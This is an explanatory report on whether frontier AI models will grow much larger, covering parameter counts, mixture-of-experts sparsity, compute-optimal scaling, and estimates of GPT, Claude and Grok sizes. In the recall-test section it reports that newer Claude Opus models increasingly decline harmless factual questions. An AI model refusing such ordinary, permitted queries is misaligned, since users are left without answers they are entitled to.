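# The debate over whether frontier AI models will become much larger again

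## How model size is counted

A large language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training and uses to predict text. For years the best models were also the biggest. Erdil recounts in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) that OpenAI went from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and then, in 2023, to GPT-4, which was rumored to have 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI never confirmed this. The trend then reversed. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that the leading models of late 2024 were around a tenth of GPT-4's size. Growth appears to have resumed in 2026, and people who follow the industry disagree about how far it will go, partly because they are counting different things.

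### Parameters, tokens and experts

A model processes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. In English, a Llama 3 token averages about 3.9 characters, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of data, now many trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers judge it by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text held out from training, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the better ones. RL normally changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so developers have to choose a size before pretraining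 begins.

In a dense model, every parameter helps process every token. Most of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a pool of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all those in the model, and active parameters are those that process a given token, meaning the chosen experts plus everything outside the pool. The sparsity ratio is total parameters divided by active parameters, so a model with a ratio of 8:1 uses an eighth of its parameters on each token.

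Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalog of published model designs, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, a ratio of about 27:1. Only 18 of the model's 898 experts, about one in fifty, process each token. The share of parameters that are active is higher than the share of experts because the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, run in full every time.

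The same model can be described as having "10 trillion" or "1.3 trillion" parameters, depending on whether the count is of total or active parameters. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of how large frontier models can get, estimates that a model at the 2026 frontier has about 1.3 trillion active parameters and, at a ratio of eight total parameters to each active one, about 10 trillion total. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and the total determines how much memory the model fills.

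### Compute-optimal training and overtraining

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Running one token through a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter, as *Inference economics of language models* (2025) sets out. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about four more. This gives the formula on which nearly every size estimate in the debate rests:

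C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula was first used for dense models. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared it with a detailed count of operations for mixture-of-experts models. The two were close at every sparsity tested, as long as N was the number of active parameters.

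A given C can buy a large model that sees few tokens or a small model that sees many. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest pretraining loss. To find it, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modeled the loss of a dense model as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training. On a fixed budget, reducing one of these two terms increases the other, and the exponents α and β determine how the best balance between them changes as the budget grows.

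Until then, labs had followed Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers therefore built very large models and trained them on relatively little data. GPT-3 and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analyzed them in three ways. All three analyses indicated that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as many of each. Hoffmann's group attributed the discrepancy with the earlier result mainly to Kaplan's group using one training length, and one schedule for shrinking the learning steps, for every model. Partway through such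 a run, the loss is higher than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached, which biases the result toward larger models. The earlier runs also mostly used much smaller models, many of them under 100 million parameters.

The researchers then tested the prediction at full scale. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens using the same training compute. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb.

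The correction substantially lowers forecasts of model size. If compute increases a hundredfold, a model should be 30 times larger under Kaplan's rule but only ten times larger under Hoffmann's.

"Optimal" here refers only to the cost of training. A developer with many users also pays for every token the model serves, and that cost rises with the number of active parameters. It can therefore make sense to overtrain a smaller model, which means training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal. The return on training compute is somewhat worse, but the model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls models like GPT-3 "undertrained" because they were too large for their token budget. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and that of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts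 at more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Meta thus used about eight times as much compute without adding parameters. Inferring a model's size from its training compute therefore requires assuming that its developer did not overtrain it.

### Dense-equivalent size

A mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters should perform better than a dense model with 1.3 trillion parameters and worse than a sufficiently trained dense model with 10 trillion. Its dense-equivalent size is the size of the dense model that would predict text equally well, which neither count alone determines. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) already defined an "effective parameter count" this way.

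Nesov assumes that the compute-optimal ratio is 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model, 120 per active parameter at a sparsity of 8:1, and 240 at 30:1. He also assumes that an 8:1 model needs a third as much compute as a dense model to reach the same loss, and that a 30:1 model needs a sixth.

Let r stand for tokens per active parameter. Then D = rN, so C = 6rN², and the compute-optimal size is

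N = √(C/6r)

Training an 8:1 model with N active parameters takes 6 × 120 × N² = 720N² of compute. A dense model needs three times as much to match it, or 2,160N². Putting that into the formula with r = 40 gives a dense equivalent of √(2,160N²/240) = 3N parameters. The same steps at 30:1 give 6N. Both results are whole multiples of N because the compute gain and the rise in tokens per parameter are the same factor in each case. For the same reason, the dense equivalent of the 8:1 model trains on 40 × 3N = 120N tokens, as many as the sparse model. On these figures, sparsity reduces the compute needed for training but not the amount of data.

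The table applies the formula to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's estimate of the compute in a large pretraining run for a 2026 model. Each row assumes enough fresh data.

| Sparsity ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Dense-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 2.3 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 93 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 8:1 | 120 | 1.3 trillion | 10.7 trillion | 161 trillion | 4.0 trillion |
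| 30:1 | 240 | 0.95 trillion | 28.5 trillion | 228 trillion | 5.7 trillion |

All three models take the same number of FLOP to pretrain. Raising the ratio of total to active parameters from 8:1 to 30:1 multiplies the total by 2.7, but the active count falls by almost a third and the dense-equivalent size rises by only about 40 percent. Headlines about total parameters can therefore make a moderate gain look very large.

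### Where the figures come from

The figure of 40 tokens per parameter comes from the Llama 3 report. Meta ran small training runs using 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP, found the best model size at each level of compute, and extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. This extrapolation already went to 3,800 times the compute of the largest experiment. Nesov extrapolates by a further factor of 34 in applying the ratio to a 2026 model.

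The ratio of 40 tokens per parameter seems fairly safe to use. In Meta's fit, the optimal number of tokens grows slightly faster than the optimal number of parameters, and extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would give about 50 tokens per parameter. The optimal model would then be only about a tenth smaller, because its size varies with the inverse square root of the ratio. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also reports that the curves of loss against model size get flatter around their minimum as compute budgets grow, so a modest error in the ratio would raise the loss only slightly. A larger concern is that the ratio depends on the training data, and Meta measured it on its own data.

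The adjustments for sparsity are less reliable. They come from the Apple study, whose training runs used 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. A 2026 frontier run is about a million times larger. Nesov read the 3x and 6x off the study's plots of loss and optimal size at different sparsities; Abnar and colleagues don't present them as results. At 10²¹ FLOP, the optimal number of active parameters falls from about 2.9 billion in a dense model to about 1.3 billion when 95 percent of experts are inactive. With compute fixed, tokens per active parameter rise by the square of that drop, or about five times. This fits Nesov's figures, since 95 percent lies between his two cases. But the same plots imply only about 20 tokens per parameter for the dense model, compared with Meta's 40. The 120 and 240 come from multiplying Meta's 40 by a ratio from Apple's experiments, on the assumption that the ratio carries over,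 and appear in neither paper.

Abnar and colleagues define sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle, but Nesov applies their results to ratios of parameters. The two measures can differ by a factor of nearly two, as they do in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The direction of the effect has held up. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, repeated the analysis at Amazon on models of up to 79 billion total parameters, this time counting sparsity in parameters. Between ratios of 2:1 and about 53:1, they found that as sparsity rises, the best model for a given number of FLOP has more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. But a lab's practical limit is time on its hardware, and very sparse models spend more of that time moving data between chips, so a cluster completes less useful arithmetic per day. In one worked example, with four servers for five days,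 the maximum sparsity favored by the FLOP analysis was infeasible, and the best ratio for the hardware was lower.

### A rougher rule, and some checks

People who run open models on their own machines often estimate dense-equivalent size with a simpler rule, √(active × total). *Mixture of experts*, an online explainer, lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, as having 37 billion active and 671 billion total parameters. The rule gives it a dense-equivalent size of about 158 billion, while interpolating between Nesov's multipliers gives about 170 billion. The two methods also give similar results at other sparsity ratios, because the rule multiplies the active count by the square root of the ratio. That square root is 2.8 at 8:1 and 5.5 at 30:1, compared with Nesov's multipliers of 3 and 6.

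The two rough rules agree, but both could be wrong. coder543, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, objects that the square-root rule is years old and no longer relevant, and there is some experimental support for this. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Ant Group that compared a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters to a dense model with 6.1 billion, both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better. The square-root rule would have made it equivalent to a dense model with 3.9 billion parameters, and Nesov's figures to one with about 4.2 billion, so both estimates were too low by around a third. The square-root rule does fit DeepSeekMoE, an older design cited in the same paper. That model has 2.8 billion active and 16 billion total parameters, which the rule makes equivalent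 to 6.7 billion, and it performed like a dense model with 7 billion. Perhaps the rule fits early mixture-of-experts models but not newer ones, though two cases are limited evidence, and both of Tian's models were trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal.

Studies also disagree on whether the advantage of sparsity grows with scale. Tian and colleagues find that it increases with training compute, in which case 3x and 6x would be too low for a frontier run. The 2022 work on effective parameter counts found that experts helped less as models got bigger, but it trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this underestimated the benefit of experts. Abnar's group saw no clear change across the compute budgets it tested. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) notes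 that studies agree that total and active parameters matter most, but that their other conclusions still differ.

Even an exact dense-equivalent size would only show that two models predict text equally well, not that they are equally good at every task. The Apple study found that among models with equal pretraining loss, sparser ones did worse on reading comprehension, possibly because they use less computation on each token. On most other tasks, models with equal loss performed about equally well. Dense-equivalent sizes therefore seem reasonable for comparing models whose sizes differ several times over, but not for distinguishing models that differ by 50 percent.

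### Trained and sold

The debate often conflates how large a model labs will train with how large a model they will sell. For the models labs train, compute-optimal calculations give the size that makes the best use of a training budget, and that size keeps growing because budgets do. The size of the models they sell also depends on serving costs, which favor smaller, overtrained models.

The largest model a lab trains can be much larger than any it offers to customers. In distillation, a lab trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading products of 2024, were probably distilled from larger models. A lab using this method might train a model of 10 trillion parameters and never release it. A forecast of ever-larger models would then be correct for the models labs train but not for the ones they offer.

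## How large frontier models have been, from GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI has published no parameter count for a flagship model since GPT-3 in 2020, and Anthropic has never published one for any Claude model. Figures since then come from a few company disclosures, outsiders' estimates, and rumors. The best-known figure, 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, is a rumor, so unlike the estimates, it comes with no method that others can check.

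### GPT-4 and the smaller models that followed

OpenAI is also rumored to have trained GPT-4 on 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. That many chips would supply about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. At a sparsity ratio of 8:1, the compute-optimal model for that budget has about 170 billion active and 1.4 trillion total parameters. The two rumors are therefore fairly consistent, although both may come from the same leak.

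Erdil's estimates of the size of 2024's models start from price and speed, which customers could see. A larger model costs more to run and usually answers more slowly. In December 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150.

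To estimate GPT-4o's size, Erdil used a cost model from the research group Epoch AI. It gives the speeds and prices at which Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 per chip-hour, could run GPT-4 and hypothetical scaled-down copies of it. If output tokens are its only revenue, a chip that earns $10 per million of them has to produce about 83 per second across all its users to break even, compared with 14 per second at GPT-4's price of $60. Only a model much smaller than GPT-4 could reach the higher figure and still give each user more than 100 tokens per second. Allowing for some markup, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters, and warned that this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

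The figure of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and served the model at about 60 tokens per second. With very good engineering, a company might have served even the original GPT-4 on those terms without losing money. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a healthy profit, which would require a model much smaller than GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also barely slowed down when users gave it 100,000 tokens of context.

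The GPT-4o estimate is also uncertain because, although scaled-down copies of GPT-4 presumably keep its sparsity ratio, OpenAI could have made GPT-4o sparser. That would allow more total parameters at the same price and speed. The general conclusion doesn't depend on this, because open models shrank too, and their sizes are public. The best open models of late 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense and outperformed the original GPT-4.

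Erdil gives four reasons for the shrinkage:

- Demand jumped after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Serving became a large part of what a model costs over its lifetime, so labs turned to overtraining and distillation.
- The Chinchilla results had shown that labs were making models too large for their data, a correction that they could make only once.
- Reasoning models made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Generating text faster than people read had been of little use, but a model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one benefits from any extra speed.
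- Labs could spend compute on generating better training data, which makes training more expensive without adding parameters.

Erdil doesn't estimate how much each of these contributed. Nesov adds a hardware limit. Nesov estimates that the compute-optimal size for a 2024 model was about 4.2 trillion total parameters at 8:1. But a pair of H100 servers, the most hardware a model could be spread across while still answering quickly, could hold only about 1.3 trillion, even with each parameter compressed to four bits. If these figures are right, a lab could have trained a compute-optimal model in 2024 but would have had trouble running it fast enough to sell.

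### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI began selling a much larger model, GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest yet. It gave no parameter count and charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service in July, after announcing the decision in April, and directed developers to the far cheaper GPT-4.1.

Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5 had about 900 billion active and 7 trillion total parameters. This assumes that OpenAI trained it for three months on 100,000 H100s, using 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that its size was compute-optimal for a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones. Nesov has since cut a similar estimate of the compute used for some of Anthropic's models by a factor of four, so 7 trillion may well be too high. A model of that size would also have been slow. It would have filled five of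 the eight-chip Blackwell servers that were becoming available, and Nesov calculates that, on them, it could have produced at most 44 tokens per second for each user.

GPT-4.5 was also weaker than some models that were probably much smaller. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o scores 127 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, but o1 and o3, OpenAI's early reasoning models, score 142.5 and 149. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss and o3's is only slightly lower, which suggests that all three were built on the same base model. Going by these scores, a much larger pretraining run added ten points, while RL on the older base added 15 to 22. OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 with comparable RL, so outsiders don't know how much the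 two would have added together.

Nesov thinks OpenAI later trained the same base model further to make GPT-5.1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, between o3 and GPT-5.1, so it may also have been smaller than GPT-4. If so, OpenAI's main products changed names several times but stayed roughly the same size from May 2024 until late 2025.

### Sizes that companies have stated

Elon Musk has been more open about the size of Grok, xAI's model. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both used a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. These figures are better than rumors because they come from the developer, but outsiders can't verify them. Musk didn't say how many of the parameters are active for each token.

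Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters by downloading its files. In mid-2024, the largest open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 followed at the end of that year with 671 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 1 trillion and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached 2.8 trillion.

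The largest open model thus has about seven times as many total parameters as the largest in 2024, but it is much sparser. Llama used all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, while Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion, about a quarter as many. The measure of size that matters most for predicting text is dense-equivalent size, which for the Kimi model is about 540 billion by the square-root rule and about 590 billion by Nesov's multipliers. By either estimate, the largest open model has grown by less than half in more than two years.

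### Estimating size from what a model knows

Open models can also help estimate the size of closed ones. Li, of the company Pine AI, starts by distinguishing skills from facts. Better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, but a model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year an obscure museum opened, because it can't work it out from anything else. Earlier experiments put the storage capacity of language models at roughly 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model that knows a great many obscure facts can't be very small.

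Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution. Others name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one real paper, system, employer or coauthor, so that guessing a plausible field earns only half credit. A question's tier depends on which of several models of different sizes can answer it. The fifth tier, for example, contains questions that Kimi K2.5 can answer but a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters can't. An audit removed 89 questions, mostly because several people or places shared a name. A model's score is its average across the seven tiers, with no penalty for wrong answers.

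Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rises by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li fitted a line to this relationship and used it to estimate a closed model's size from its score. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score considerably better than active parameters, so the method estimates total size. To test it, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of about 1.5, and 86 percent of the predictions were within a factor of three. The 90 percent range for a single model extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate.

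The table compares these estimates with figures from other sources. The sizes for GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from applying Li's line to their scores of 68.6 and 65.4 percent.

| Model | Total parameters estimated from recall (90% range) | Other figure for total parameters | Status of the other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 trillion (0.2–2.0) | 1.8 trillion | Rumored |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 trillion (0.1–1.3) | 0.2 trillion | Estimated by Erdil from price and speed |
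| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion (0.6–6.3) | 3 trillion | Stated by Musk |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1–11.2) | 10.7 trillion | Estimated by Nesov from assumed compute, for Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15.1) | 10.7 trillion | Estimated by Nesov from assumed compute, tentatively |

Every figure in the third column falls inside the range estimated from recall, but this is weak evidence because the ranges are so wide. Most of the recall estimates are lower than the alternatives, possibly because cautious models decline to answer some questions and get no credit for facts they know. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not to smaller models, and treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

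The line overestimates the size of other models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scores like a model about four times its size, perhaps because Meta trained it on so many tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, a further-trained version of that model, scores like one with 490 billion parameters. Penalizing wrong answers barely changes how well the line fits the open models, but it changes the size estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three, depending on the developer. Only two of the models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more, so the figures for the largest closed models are extrapolations.

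The method can be far off, as its estimates for OpenAI's models show. It puts o3 at 2.1 trillion parameters, about five times its figure for GPT-4o, although the two probably share a base model. Reasoning before answering could explain the gap, since it helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which on the method's line corresponds to a twelvefold increase in size, even though the parameters hadn't changed. GPT-4.1's recall suggests about 2.2 trillion parameters, which is harder to explain because the model doesn't reason at length and OpenAI sold it for slightly less than GPT-4o. It may be a very sparse model that stores facts across a large total number of parameters but uses few of them at a time, which would keep the price down. Its training data may also have included more obscure facts.

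The evidence that GPT-5.5 is large is stronger than the evidence for its estimated parameter count. On the sixth tier, without extended reasoning, it answered 67.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 16.5 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Scoring rules or refusals are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The gap slightly exaggerates the difference between closed and open models, because the sixth tier consists of questions that an open model, Kimi K2.5, had failed. Even so, GPT-5.5 very probably has more than 1.6 trillion parameters, though how many more is uncertain.

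### Mythos, Fable and GPT-6

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June. 机器之心 reports pretraining losses for the two models that match to three decimal places, which would make sense if they share a base model. Nesov treats the two lines as one size class.

Nesov's estimate of 10.7 trillion total parameters for Mythos 5 is based on the electricity supply, not on a leak or the model's behavior. A leading AI company probably had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and might have used 300 megawatts of it, enough to power about 200,000 H100s, for one pretraining run. Nesov assumes that the chips ran for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed, using eight-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than sixteen-bit arithmetic. This gives a total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov converts into a model size using further assumptions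 about sparsity and data. The calculation estimates the size of model that Anthropic could have trained, which may not be the size it did train.

Prices do little to settle how large these models are. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5 and $5 for Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5 could be less than twice as large and have a higher profit margin, so prices alone don't establish even the ratio of their sizes. Nesov thinks Mythos 5 has at most about twice as many active parameters, but this assumes that it took no more than about four times as much compute to pretrain as Opus 4. Nesov then uses the prices to argue that Anthropic's margin on Mythos 5 is probably at least as high as on Opus 4.6.

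Li sees a real increase in the scale of OpenAI's models at GPT-5.5, which scores 82.6 percent on the recall test. The releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 score between 68 and 72 percent. Li also compared successive models' wrong answers about rare facts, since models that share parameters tend to make the same mistakes. Each release after GPT-5 shared so few errors with its predecessor that Li classifies it as newly trained. This is evidence against Nesov's view that GPT-5.1 descends from GPT-4o, unless long additional pretraining can change which mistakes a model makes about obscure facts.

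OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, which was rumored before its release to have 10 trillion parameters. OpenAI's chart shows that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a much lower pretraining loss than GPT-4.5. However, better data and training methods reduce loss, as does a larger model, so the parameter count can't be calculated from the loss.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ disclosure

The best official evidence on the size of recent closed models is a statement about compute. Anthropic had made a similar statement once before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, as saying Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that it had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train", and that future models would be much bigger.

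This allows a rough check on Erdil's price-based estimate of 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has nearly the same pretraining loss as 3.7. At $3 per chip-hour and 40 percent of peak speed, $30 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in sixteen-bit arithmetic. The compute-optimal model for that much compute would have about 245 billion parameters if dense, or 1.1 trillion in total at a ratio of 8:1. Erdil's estimate lies between the two, but the agreement is loose, and Anthropic's cost may have covered only the training added for version 3.7.

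Anthropic made the later disclosure on December 4, 2026, when it released its pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to OpenAI's release of its own. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was lead author of the 2020 scaling paper that had favored very large models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the accompanying statement on compute as saying that Anthropic's frontier models mostly took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less."

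California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to define frontier models, as 机器之心 notes. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, because algorithms are improving quickly.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that the limit held for most of the company's 2026 Claude releases, and that some of these had advanced the frontier. So some frontier models were under the limit, but not necessarily most of them, although backslashN's summary and a heading in the 机器之心 article both interpret his statement that way. Anthropic released many Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in 2026, so "most" could be true even if every Mythos and Fable model exceeded the limit.

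Nesov makes this point in a reply to backslashN. Nesov thinks the models above the limit could be the whole Mythos and Fable line and probably Opus 5.5, while those below it probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so a statement about 2026 releases doesn't strictly cover it. This outsider's inference is plausible because several of those Opus models were near the frontier when they came out, but Anthropic has not said which models it meant.

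According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the 10²⁶ figure also includes RL and all other training after pretraining. The compute-optimal formula applies only to pretraining, so using the full 10²⁶ gives a model size that is somewhat too large. If RL and other later training took half the compute, the model would be about 30 percent smaller than that estimate.

The count also covers only the training run. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need a lot of it. A company can therefore use far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to develop a model whose training run took less than that.

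### What 10²⁶ FLOP allows

The table converts several amounts of compute into model sizes, as if all of it were used for pretraining. It uses Nesov's original assumptions about tokens per parameter and dense-equivalent size.

| Training compute | Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Dense-equivalent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's stated limit for most 2026 models | 8:1 | 370 billion | 3.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
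| 10²⁶ FLOP, the same limit | 30:1 | 260 billion | 7.9 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Nesov's newer figure for Fable 5 | 8:1 | 650 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Nesov's original figure for Mythos 5 | 8:1 | 1.3 trillion | 10.7 trillion | 4.0 trillion |

These sizes are limits only for a developer that follows the compute-optimal ratio. A lab could train a model with a trillion active parameters on 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has little reason to. The model would see about 17 tokens per active parameter instead of the compute-optimal 120, and would perform worse than a smaller model trained with the same compute. The table is more likely to overestimate a model's size, because an overtrained model has fewer parameters than the ratio implies. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic both keep pretraining models they have already released. Fable 5.2, for example, may be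 Fable 5.0 with more training, in which case the extra compute added no parameters.

The limit constrains total parameters much less than active ones. Without knowing how sparse Anthropic's models are, we can't rule out a total of 8 trillion for a model under 10²⁶ FLOP. The recall test's central estimate for Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, close to what 10²⁶ FLOP would give at 8:1, but its range also includes every other total in the table.

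The disclosure led Nesov to revise several numbers. The original guess for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 650 billion active parameters. Nesov now favors about a quarter of that compute and 450 billion active parameters, or 3.6 trillion total at an 8:1 ratio of total to active parameters. The compute estimate fell by more than the smaller size alone would explain because Nesov also lowered the compute-optimal ratio from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60. Halving the ratio makes a model about 40 percent larger for the same compute. With that change, a model at the 10²⁶ limit would have 530 billion active and 4.2 trillion total parameters, and Fable 5, at 3 × 10²⁶, would have about 910 billion and 7.3 trillion.

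The revision also shows that price alone can't distinguish a larger model on well-used chips from a smaller one on poorly used chips. Opus still costs the same, and Nesov still wants the estimate to match what is known of Anthropic's profit margins. A smaller model should be cheaper to serve, so to fit the same price and margins, Nesov now assumes that Anthropic's chips achieve about 40 percent of their theoretical performance when serving customers, down from 60 to 70 percent in the earlier estimate.

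Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable, but Anthropic has not confirmed it, and it may change again. He also estimates that training methods introduced during 2026 have about the same effect as tripling the compute. A lab using them could build a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ FLOP, and that model would probably be smaller. A new model's capabilities are therefore a poor guide to its size.

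If sparsity and tokens per parameter stay the same, a model at Anthropic's 10²⁶ limit would be about twice as large as one trained on GPT-4's rumored 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fable 5 would be nearly four times as large on Nesov's newer figure, and Mythos 5 about eight times as large on the original one. GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3, which came out less than three years earlier. Even the highest of these estimates implies less growth since GPT-4, over a slightly longer period.

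## Who expects larger models and who does not

Forecasters disagree less about the models of 2026 than about later ones. Most accept that a leading company can train and sell a model with a few trillion parameters. Vladimir Nesov sees such models as an early step toward ones with hundreds of trillions. Others expect the models people use to level off at or below about 10 trillion. Still others expect companies to train very large models but seldom sell them. Some hold parts of more than one view.

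### A return to much larger models

The most detailed case for growth is a projection Nesov published in 2026, in which the largest models grow from 10 trillion total parameters that year to 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031.

The calculation extends his estimate for Mythos 5, which started from a company with 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. He expects a leading AI company to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 10 at the end of 2027. For later years he uses an estimate of the world's AI compute from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, and arrives at 40 gigawatts per company by the end of 2030. In most years he assigns 25 to 30 percent of the total to pretraining the largest model.

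Nesov again assumes that each run lasts three months at 40 percent of peak speed, and he uses the compute-optimal formula to convert the resulting compute into active parameters. To get total parameters, he multiplies by eight through 2027 and by 30 from 2028, when he expects much larger racks of chips to be in use. He also assumes that only 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data exist. Where the formula requires more, he compensates partly by repeating data and partly by enlarging the model.

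Finally, he checks whether a company could serve the result fast enough. A model too big for one rack can run on several in sequence, but every token then has to pass through all of them. Nesov wants the memory to be fast enough for 80 tokens per second per user, and assumes a threefold speedup from guessing several tokens ahead, which leaves 37.5 milliseconds for each pass. Half of the memory holds parameters and half holds users' contexts. If reading a chip's whole memory takes t milliseconds, a pass through N racks takes

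(N + 1) × t/2

For Nvidia's GB200 chips, t is 24, so a model can span two racks. For the later Rubin Ultra chips, t is about 13, which allows four racks. Together, those four racks have about 440 terabytes of memory, half of which can hold 440 trillion parameters at four bits each.

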